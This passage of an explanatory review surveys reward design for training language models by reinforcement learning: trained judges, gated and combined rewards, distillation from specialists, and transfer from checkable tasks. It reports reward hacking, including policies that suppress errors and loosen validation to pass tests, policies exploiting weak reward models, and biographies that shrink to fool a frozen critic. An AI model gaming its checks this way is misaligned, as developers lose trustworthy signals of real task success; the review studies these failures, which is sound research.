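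The judge for open-ended chat was the 1.7B model without judge training, so the trained judge's success in mathematics does not carry over directly. With the untrained judge, the policy won 8.5% of comparisons on difficult prompts, compared with 6.0% with the better preference reward model. In creative writing, it won 14.7%, compared with 15.8%.

### A critic that looks for the worst mistake

Aggarwal and colleagues' judge stops learning once policy training begins. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, keep training the judge, which they call a critic, throughout. A response that must meet many requirements is fully correct only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

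all requirements met = minimum over requirements c of R(c)

where R(c) is 1 if the response meets requirement c and 0 if it does not. A perfect critic would find a failed requirement whenever one existed, so a single check would be as good as checking them all.

In one experiment, the policy writes a short biography, the critic picks out a claim that is probably wrong, and an outside validator checks it against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is wrong, the policy gets 1 if it is right, and the other gets 0. With eight-sentence biographies and an 8B Qwen3 model, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The validator's software also measured final accuracy, but it did so for both methods.

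Wu and colleagues then froze the critic while the policy, now a 4B model, kept learning. The policy learned to write biographies that said less. They looked slightly more accurate than those written with a learning critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but contained an average of 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%.

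### Where the judge's labels come from

Training a judge by reinforcement learning still requires a checker to determine which of the judge's verdicts are right. The accuracy of that checker matters. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's findings with random ones, factual accuracy fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%.

Labels in mathematics have a firm basis because an answer key or an expert can establish that a solution is wrong. Shao and colleagues could automate their labelling because a specific flaw in a proof is either there or not. Wikipedia similarly provides a reference for checking biographies. When a stronger model provides the labels, as GPT-OSS-120B did for Aggarwal and colleagues, the judge may also learn that model's mistakes.

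For essays, advice and conversation, developers have to rely on human preferences or on artificial pairs like those of Whitehouse and colleagues. A judge can learn from artificial pairs to spot a response that misses the request, but these pairs contain little information about what makes a good essay better than an adequate one. Human comparisons contain that information, along with the raters' disagreements and biases. RLHF has always used such comparisons, so on these tasks a reasoning judge may make better use of the same kind of labels without being any closer to an automatic checker.

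## The case for combining several rewards

A general assistant has to solve equations, repair software and answer worried patients, and no single grader suits all of these tasks. The laboratories that train such assistants mostly combine the rewards described so far, using a checker where one exists and learned rewards elsewhere. They expect the checker to limit the damage from a faulty learned reward, and the learned reward to distinguish between answers that receive the same yes-or-no verdict. Whether this works depends on how the training program combines the rewards.

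### A grader for each prompt

Routing is the simplest arrangement. Each prompt carries a label, and the training program sends the responses to the grader for that label. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes two routes. For tasks such as mathematics, code and logic, programs and a judge compare the answer with a known solution. For helpfulness and safety, a judge grades the response against a detailed rubric and a reference answer.

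GRPO suits routing because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so a test result is never compared with a rubric score. But it also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so a judge's slight preference between two chat replies can count as much as the difference between a wrong and a right answer in mathematics. A developer who distrusts the judge has to limit its influence in another way, such as including fewer chat prompts.

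Routing alone can't handle a prompt that needs both kinds of grading. A reply about drug doses should be correct and easy to follow, so the program has to combine two scores into one reward.

### Weights and gates

Suppose a checker scores correctness and a judge scores style. A wrong but pleasant answer gets 0 for correctness and 0.9 for style, while a right but curt one gets 1 and 0.1. The program can take a weighted sum of the scores, or it can use a gate, which counts the style score only if the answer is correct.

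| Combination | Wrong but pleasant | Right but curt |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Correctness 0.4, style 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Gate (correctness × style) | 0 | 0.1 |

Here the right answer scores higher overall if correctness carries more than 44% of the weight. Above 50%, it would score higher regardless of style, as long as correctness and style are both scored from 0 to 1. Many reward models produce scores with no fixed range, so no weight can guarantee that the right answer ranks first.

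Even a very large weight on correctness fails when every response in the group is wrong, because only style then affects the advantage. However small the weight on style, the policy learns to improve the style of wrong answers. If a gate sets the reward for wrong answers to zero, all the rewards in the group are zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, found that when one objective is much easier than another, the policy often pursues the easier one regardless of how the rewards are weighted. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better than larger weights alone. With this condition in place, changing the weights also had the intended effect.

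Liu and colleagues also found that the usual method, adding the rewards and then normalizing the total, loses information. For example, if one response in a group of two receives neither of two yes-or-no rewards, the other gets the same advantage whether it receives one or both. GDPO instead normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results, so receiving both rewards gives twice the advantage of receiving one. With a 1.5B model, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME problems by up to 6.3% over GRPO.

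The rewards in those experiments covered correctness, format, length and bugs, all of which a program can check. Normalizing each reward separately could cause problems with a judge's scores. In the example above, the right answer would get +1 for correctness and −1 for style, and the wrong answer would get the reverse. With equal weights, both total zero, and the policy learns no preference for the right answer.

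Xiaomi uses a gate for some programming tasks. The formula in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a later model, is:

reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

The test result is 0 or 1. The other two scores come from a grader that inspects the finished code and the steps the policy took, using rubrics that a model wrote after comparing several earlier attempts at the same task. Xiaomi applies the formula to tasks the policy usually passes, where the tests alone often give every response the same reward. A passing response with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would earn 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 would earn 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

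However, a gate carries the checker's mistakes into the combined reward. A correct answer that the checker rejects gets no reward, no matter how highly the judge rates it, and rule-based checkers reject many correct answers.

### Ranking responses on each side of the verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, try to make the gate less strict without removing it. They first compared the two kinds of grader on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to match. The best rule-based checker accepted 68% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones. A 7B reward model for mathematics accepted 62% to 92% of the correct ones, depending on the threshold, but also 18% to 46% of the wrong ones. By Gupta and Joshi's formula for the effect of grading errors, the checker preserves 68% of the learning signal and the reward model at most 51%.

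Their method, HERO, uses the checker to divide each group into accepted and rejected responses. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately on each side, a step they call stratified normalization:

s = (score − lowest score on that side) / (highest − lowest score on that side)

reward = 1 − β + 2βs if the checker accepts the response

reward = −α + 2αs if the checker rejects it

With α and β both at 0.05, accepted responses receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. Suppose the checker accepts two responses with scores of 2 and 6 and rejects two with scores of 1 and 9. The accepted ones receive 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones −0.05 and 0.05, so the response with a score of 9 still receives a much lower reward than either accepted one.

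If the checker rejects every response in a group, the responses still get different rewards, so the policy can learn from questions on which a plain gate gives no signal. But on those questions, the reward model alone ranks the responses. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the narrow range doesn't limit the reward model's influence, because the division scales the differences back up.

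Tao and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen3 model on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. In the table, "easy" and "hard" describe how easily a rule can check the answers. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Reward | Easy training, easy tests | Easy training, hard tests | Hard training, easy tests | Hard training, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 48.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
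| Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO did best in every column and also had the highest averages with a weaker 8B model. But its large lead on the hard tests came from training on problems the checker could handle. When the training problems were hard to check, HERO finished only 1.7 and 2.8 points ahead of the reward model. The checker had rejected a sampled solution to each of these problems, so some may have been hard to solve rather than hard to check. HERO's lead also shrinks when the rule-based checker is replaced by a judge that compared answers with the reference. After training on easy-to-check problems, the judge reached 62.5% on the hard tests, which cuts HERO's lead from 9.2 points to 3.8.

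The ablations all use easy training and show which parts of the method mattered. The last column gives results on HardVerify-Math, which has 250 problems and is the smaller of the two hard tests.

| Variant | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO with a 72B reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| HERO without prompt weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Weighted sum, checker 90% | 55.9 | 60.4 |
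| Weighted sum, checker 50% | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, checker 10% | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |

A weighted sum of the two rewards barely improved on the checker alone, so how the rewards were combined mattered far more than the size of the reward model. The ranking of rejected responses seems to matter most. When Tao and colleagues used graded rewards for rejected responses but kept a flat reward for accepted ones, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easy tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the hard ones. This fits the error rates, because the correct answers that a strict checker misses are all among the rejected responses.

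The evidence for prompt weighting is less convincing. HERO multiplies all the rewards in a group by a factor that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Standard GRPO would cancel that factor when it divides by the standard deviation, so the weighting can help only in a version that skips this division. The gain on HardVerify-Math is about ten problems.

Tao and colleagues also trained with the reward model alone, and the results show why it needs to be combined with another reward. When they trained on hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps. But accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero. When they trained on easy-to-check problems, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

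HERO needs a checker to divide each group of responses into correct and incorrect, and the experiments cover only mathematics. For an essay, all the responses would be in the same category, and the differences in reward would again depend entirely on the reward model.

### From one mixture to merged specialists

Lambert (2026) recounts in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that DeepSeek's R1 had two rounds of reinforcement learning, the first on reasoning and the second after more fine-tuning. The second round routed reasoning tasks to rule-based rewards and, near the end, general tasks to a preference reward model. Later in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 used three types of reward in its general stage: rules, a judge with a reference answer, and a preference reward model for tasks without one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own open-ended responses against rubrics. Its developers kept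 training this self-critique on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that objective results would improve its subjective judgments.

DeepSeek's V3.2 also trained on different kinds of task in one mixed stage. Nvidia had previously used separate stages for different tasks, but took a similar approach to DeepSeek's in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). Four months later, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) described a joint stage for checkable tasks, followed by separate stages for software engineering and human preferences. Nvidia used the joint stage so that each update would reflect every task, which helps prevent the policy from losing one skill as it gains another.

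Mixing has its own drawback. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), each new type of task leaves fewer examples of every other type in a training batch, which dilutes the signal for each. Xiaomi's answer, which Nvidia and DeepSeek have since adopted, is to train separate specialists and merge them by on-policy distillation. Each specialist learns from the reward that suits its field. A student model then writes its own responses, and the specialist for that field, called the teacher, rates every token:

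advantage of a token = log P(token | teacher) − log P(token | student)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. The program never has to add a rubric score to a test result, because each specialist has already turned its own reward into token probabilities. A specialist that has learned to exploit its judge can therefore teach the student to do the same.

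*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared merging with the alternatives on a 30B Qwen3 model trained in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the specialists score 1, merging by distillation scored 0.94, mixed reinforcement learning 0.88, fine-tuning on the specialists' responses 0.82, and reinforcement learning on one field after another 0.78. The lead over mixing is modest, and mixing did better on two of the five benchmarks. All five have automatic checks, so the results don't show how the methods compare on conversation or writing.

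In Xiaomi's results with MiMo-V2-Flash, merging raised the model's score on difficult chat prompts from 50.0 to 54.1 but lowered its creative-writing score from 90.1 to 86.2. On both tasks, the best available teacher was the student's own earlier version, whereas in mathematics and software engineering the teachers were stronger specialists.

Distillation also brings back the problem of choosing weights, since developers have to decide how much each teacher counts. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists this and how to handle conflicts between teachers among the choices every such system must make. In the first merging stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the alignment teacher has a 30% share and three teachers for images and video have 20% each. Nvidia found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell. *Open-MOPD*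 (2026) addresses such imbalances by adjusting how much training each field receives.

The method has still spread quickly. Lambert lists OpenAI's latest GPT models among those that use it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced V3.2's entire mixed stage with distillation from more than ten specialists. To train the specialists, DeepSeek uses rules or test cases for easily checked tasks and a generative reward model with rubrics for the rest. It has dropped the separate preference reward model it used for R1. The policy itself now acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek describes the scores as highly robust and says that the approach needs few human labels. But because the policy and the judge share parameters, they may also share blind spots, which the reward would not expose.

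Nvidia observed that as its policies grew more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller. Using reward models that reason helped, but substantial failures remained. For the chat specialist of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia therefore built a larger generative reward model from an early version of Ultra. For the specialist in instruction following and factuality, it combined checkable tasks with preference rewards so that the specialist would not overfit to the checks and become less helpful in general.

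### Separating one reward from everything else

Company reports describe what laboratories do, but they rarely show which reward produced which improvement. MiMo-V2.6-Pro solved 71.9% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, while its predecessor solved 19.0%. Between the two models, Xiaomi changed the training tasks, the scale of training, the grading and the way it merges specialists. Automatic tests could also still check most of the reinforcement learning tasks. Coding made up 68% of them, and visual design, the main subjective category, made up 13%.

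Even a large gain on open-ended work may not come from the reward. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional documents and other office work, Nvidia's student model rose from 28.9 to 46.7 after distillation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the score reached only 35.3 without the short round of fine-tuning that preceded distillation. That fine-tuning used examples from a stronger model, so imitation explains much of the improvement.

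*MiMo-V2.6* reports one of the few direct tests of a reward component. For most programming tasks, a grader compares all the responses in a group, ranks those that pass the tests, and shifts positive advantage from the worse passing responses to the better ones. For example, if two of four responses pass, each has an advantage of 0.5 before any division by the standard deviation. If the grader gives the better one a quality factor of 1 and the other 0.5, their advantages become 0.67 and 0.33, and the total stays the same.

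Xiaomi trained the smaller MiMo-V2.6 model on code with and without this grader. Without it, responses quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving reliably. With it, the pass rate kept rising through step 52 and responses lengthened slowly. Separate audits found that policies trained without the grader increasingly used workarounds such as suppressing errors and loosening validation. The comparison combines two changes, because the grader also cancels the reward of any response that relied on a leaked solution. Still, it shows that a learned judge can usefully supplement a checker, at least when the checker first determines which responses pass.

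For open-domain tasks where it found reliable rewards hard to design, Xiaomi trained the specialists by fine-tuning them on synthetic demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, and then merged them with the others. It says this approach is meant for areas including scientific research and long-running game development.

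## The case for training on checkable tasks and relying on transfer

Every substitute for a checker makes mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit many of them. A developer can avoid this problem by using reinforcement learning only on mathematics, code and other checkable tasks, and relying on the habits a model learns there to carry over to other work. Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), says that models trained on checkable rewards learned on their own to split a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they had worked it out. Lawyers and doctors also plan, check their work and abandon ideas that fail. If these skills are general, a model may be able to learn them on mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and use them in other fields.

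### What the laboratories have said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended a version of this view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text. Generalization came only with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as it spreads from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. When Patel pressed him on tasks that nobody can verify, he replied, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't."

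He is slightly less sure about planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He also counts subjective rewards, such as those in RLHF, among the objectives worth scaling, so he isn't proposing to rely on transfer alone.

OpenAI has credited general methods for two of its best-known results in mathematics. In July 2025, one of its models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, whose announcement Willison quotes, attributed this to advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning". In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* that a model had disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not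 a system trained specifically for mathematics.

Neither result is strong evidence of transfer to open-ended work. A general-purpose model may still have trained heavily on mathematics, and proofs, unlike novels, are either sound or flawed. Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, also wrote that progress on long proofs requires "going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". This suggests that OpenAI did not rely only on training on final answers to improve proof-writing.

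### How mathematics training affects other skills

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that succeeded in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning did so more consistently than those trained by SFT. Because the models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B on about 47,000 mathematics problems by each method. The SFT version learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, and the reinforcement learning version was trained using GRPO with a reward for correct final answers.

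| Test (% correct) | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, average of four tests | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (detecting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

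Reinforcement learning and SFT both improved other kinds of reasoning, including science, code and planning, but SFT seriously damaged non-reasoning skills. Huan and colleagues trace the difference to how much each method changed the model. They asked both versions for a resignation email and compared each token with the original model's predictions. After reinforcement learning, 14 tokens had moved in rank, compared with 158 after SFT. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematical chain of thought.

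A model that changes little keeps its old skills but may not improve them. The score for following instructions rose by only 0.8 points. Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics. For the last four tests in the table, the index is 29% after reinforcement learning, but almost nine-tenths of that comes from CoQA. The original model scored only 10% on CoQA, possibly because it had trouble with the answer format. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics does little harm than that it teaches general skills. All the tests have known answers, so they do not measure whether the model gives better advice.

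### Fields that need their own training data

Transfer also varies between checkable fields. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable examples in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting a program's behaviour without running it). They trained each of several 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from a single field, then tested it on all six.

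Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained in other fields, but they improved substantially at logic, simulation and table tasks only when trained on examples of those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed the models to a lot of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning in almost any field could draw out what they had learned, whereas less familiar tasks required new skills. On zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to match people with houses and other attributes from a list of clues, three 7B models trained on mathematics or mainly scientific subjects scored at most 1%, while a 7B model trained on the full Guru collection scored 39.4%.

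Even between familiar fields, transfer depended on how hard the tasks were. Training in other fields raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests much more than on hard ones. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a basic programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

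Amodei's answer to such gaps is to train on a wider range of tasks. Training on all six fields together worked at least as well as training on each separately, but the benefit did not clearly extend to other fields. On two benchmarks outside the six, the 7B Guru model scored 35.8% and 18.6%, while Ma and colleagues' General-Reasoner scored 39.6% and 19.8%. However, a large laboratory can cover far more than six fields.

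### From mathematics to chat

If transfer is easier to domains that are familiar from pretraining, training on checkable tasks should improve conversation, because pretraining data contains so much ordinary prose. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, varying the type of prompt and the reward while keeping the algorithm and the number of prompts (5,000) the same. The multi-subject questions came from Ma and colleagues' collection. The two chat scores in the table are the percentages of comparisons won against a fixed rival model, as judged by Qwen2-72B.

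| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule-based checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Preference reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Multi-subject | Answer-matching model | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Multi-subject | Preference reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Preference reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

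Mathematics training with a checker produced 45% of the gain that chat training did on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard, which is substantial transfer from problems very different from chat requests. An 8B model followed the same pattern, scoring 35.6% on AlpacaEval after mathematics training and 63.6% after chat training.

Yin and colleagues started from a base model that had not been trained as an assistant, so the gain from mathematics may come more from learning to give a complete, orderly reply than from reasoning. The gain also levelled off early. General-Reasoner, trained on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, while chat training on about 1,000 prompts reached 34.8%. More checkable questions of this kind evidently do not close the gap with chat training, although a wider range of tasks might.

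Transfer also worked in the other direction. Chat training, which never used a reference answer, improved MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did. Mathematics training scored slightly higher on the harder AIME problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that already reasoned well. Training mainly on writing, instructions and decision-making left one model's mathematics and science scores almost unchanged and raised another's GPQA-Diamond score from 51.6% to 58.7%. These results weaken the idea that mathematics is an especially good source of general habits.

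The chat comparison somewhat favours the preference reward model, because that model and the judge may give high scores to the same kinds of answers. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, chat training's lead over mathematics training on AlpacaEval fell from 31 points to 13. A more important limitation is that Yin and colleagues did not let the models think at length before answering, which left little room for the planning and checking that the transfer view relies on.

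Developers can combine different kinds of training. Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics first and then on chat, and it scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, higher than with either kind of training alone. However, it scored only 48.8% on AlpacaEval.

### Planning without checking

Writing has been a weak point since the first reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4o by asking people which replies they preferred on difficult, open-ended prompts (*Learning to reason with LLMs*). *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that people preferred o1-preview for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but GPT-4o for personal writing.

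Later reasoning models do only slightly better at writing than their non-reasoning counterparts. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared three such pairs. The cleanest comparison is Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without thinking first. Thinking raised its 2025 AIME score from 20.9% to 67.3%, but its WritingBench score only from 71.2 to 71.8. The other two pairs differed by 0.9 and 0.2 points on WritingBench.

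To find out why, Liu and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to classify the steps in the models' chains of thought. Checking answers and backtracking helped the models reach correct solutions in mathematics but were largely absent in writing, where the models mostly planned. This is direct evidence against the idea that a model applies its mathematical habits wherever they would help. It does not rule out every form of transfer, because mathematics training could have improved Qwen3-8B's writing in both of its modes, which share the same parameters.

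Developers can teach these habits for writing directly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples of drafting, criticism and revision, then used reinforcement learning to reward useful revisions. The model scored 83.8 on WritingBench, compared with 78.4 after reinforcement learning without those additions. But a judge had to supply the criticism and the rewards, so this approach loses the main advantage of relying on transfer.

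Even on checkable tasks, training may not improve qualities that the checker doesn't measure. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) argues that RLVR often neglects style and structure, and links RLVR to unnatural-sounding responses and a loss of variety. Its method adds a reward for resembling human examples. In bug fixing, models trained this way made much smaller changes to the code than models trained with RLVR alone, with the same success rate.

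### Tasks that a model cannot repeat cheaply

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay of June 2026, that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents testing its checkout, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Developers can build imitation websites, but Patel says this takes a lot of labour, which he thinks is an underrated reason why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding.

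Karpathy also said that progress depends on being able to make repeated attempts. Patel attributes this to models learning very little from each attempt, so that they need many. A business, a court case or an election campaign may take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to see whether it mattered.

Patel also doubts that short tasks prepare a model for long ones. His evidence is a remark by Amodei that models trained on short contexts may perform worse on longer ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark was about the length of text a model processes, which is only part of what makes a long project difficult.

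The best reply is that a model doesn't need to practise every task if it can learn new ones while doing them. In the February interview, Amodei said that models need far more training than people do, but once trained they adapt very well to whatever a long context contains. Patel acknowledges this possibility in his essay, suggesting that a large enough context might hold an employee's first six months of experience. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei* defends building training environments on the more practical ground that they clearly work and learning on the fly does not. That defence supports the laboratories' spending but weakens Amodei's reply, which depends on models learning on the fly.

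Patel's example of computer use has since become weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced state-of-the-art results in using computers and browsers. However, Patel had predicted rapid progress once models could build realistic copies of applications to practise on, so the improvement supports the transfer view only if it came without much practice on such copies.

Patel calls the extent of transfer an open empirical question. He expects training on checkable tasks to produce agents competent enough to start real work and then learn from it. He discusses on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is the model with a long work session in its context and the student is the same model without that session. This method needs no checker, but in his example the student learns from a week's work only if the user gives the work a thumbs up, so the training would again depend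 on human preferences.

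## The case that open-ended tasks lie beyond the method

If skills learned on checkable tasks don't carry over well enough to open-ended ones, developers need a reward that can replace the checker. A sceptic can argue that no such reward will work, however good the judge or detailed the rubric. Four arguments support this view, though much of the evidence comes from researchers who don't draw such a strong conclusion.

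### Every substitute is a proxy

Preference scores, rubric scores and the probability of a reference answer all tend to rise with quality, but they are only proxies for it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes that don't improve quality.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. If we pick the highest-scoring of many responses, on average half of its lead comes from quality and half from error. Picking it is still better than picking at random, so errors of this kind slow training without reversing it. Training can do harm only if there are responses whose scores keep rising after their quality has stopped improving. One example is the meaningless text that one of the matching models in mathematics wrongly accepted.

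Most judges probably have such weak points, but a policy has to find them. Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy cannot exploit a weak point if it is too weak to produce the text that triggers it. The danger should therefore grow as policies become more capable. In one study they cover, Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Whether a policy hacks its reward also depends on how long it trains and how much reward it can earn without hacking.

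If the argument rests only on the reward being a proxy, it would also rule out training with software tests, which are proxies too. In its audits, Xiaomi found policies that suppressed errors to pass such tests. A sceptic has to show that judges of open-ended work have more weak points than tests do, and that developers cannot repair those weak points as fast as policies find them.

### What a model can learn from its own judgement

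The second argument applies to policies that grade themselves, or that take their rewards from similar models. Such a policy receives no facts from outside, so it is unclear what it could learn. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a simple version of the process. A model writes many answers to a question, grades them itself, and trains on those it grades highly. The most it can gain in one round, if it learns to reproduce the selected answers exactly, is what they call the generation-verification gap:

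gap = average quality of the answers after selection − average quality of all the answers

For example, if 40 of 100 answers are correct and the model keeps 50, of which 30 are correct, accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 points. If the model selects no better than chance, the gap is zero.

Improvement requires that the answers vary in quality, that the model's grades help identify the better ones, and that training reproduce the selected answers faithfully. Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question. A model usually can't recognise a fact it doesn't know. On trivia questions, Qwen2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered 14% to 41% correctly, but the gap never reached 1 point.

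Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, yet on small 4-by-4 puzzles the 7B model had no gap. The 72B model had a gap of 17 points, with an accuracy of 8.8%. A model that judges its own answers must be able to verify them, even if the task is easy to verify in principle, as in Wei's account.

The gap also shrinks with repeated self-training. On grade-school mathematics, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models from 7B to 72B parameters. The models became more likely to produce a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to produce one in many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so the training made those answers less likely.

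### Self-improvement as sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can improve without new information. A model may contain knowledge that it has difficulty using. It can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer among all possible texts can be extremely hard. Training can do that search in advance through what they call sharpening, which shifts probability towards the answers to which the model already assigns the highest probability.

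In the reinforcement learning version, the reward is the log-probability of an answer under the original model, and a penalty of strength β limits how far the policy moves from that model. The best possible policy then has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ (original probability)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β at 0.25, the exponent is 5, so the first answer's probability rises to 0.92 and the second's falls to 0.07. Accuracy therefore rises from 50% to 92% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 7% if the second is.

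Huang and colleagues prove that training can reach a sharpened model, assuming that the model being trained can represent the sharpened behaviour and that the original model gives its most probable answer a reasonable chance of appearing, a condition known as coverage. Their basic guarantee for reinforcement learning also requires the most probable answer to be clearly more probable than the next.

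Coverage is hard to achieve for long answers. The number of samples needed grows with the average of 1 divided by the top answer's probability. The average is 2 if that probability is 0.5, but about 1.4 billion if the answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Huang and colleagues show that accepting any nearly optimal answer makes this requirement much weaker, and that active exploration can sometimes avoid it.

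Huang and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the most probable answer is a good one. They support this with experiments on reasoning tasks, in which choosing the most probable of 50 samples often improved accuracy. The assumption is much less plausible for a short story, where the most probable text may be the most conventional.

Longer training can reduce performance when a model's confidence and correctness diverge. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to interaction between problems during training and derives a threshold for its size.

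He et al. studied only tasks with checkable answers and excluded general self-rewarding methods. Some of the rewards they studied are unavailable on open-ended tasks. For example, a majority vote requires answers that can match.

### Mistakes that nobody listed

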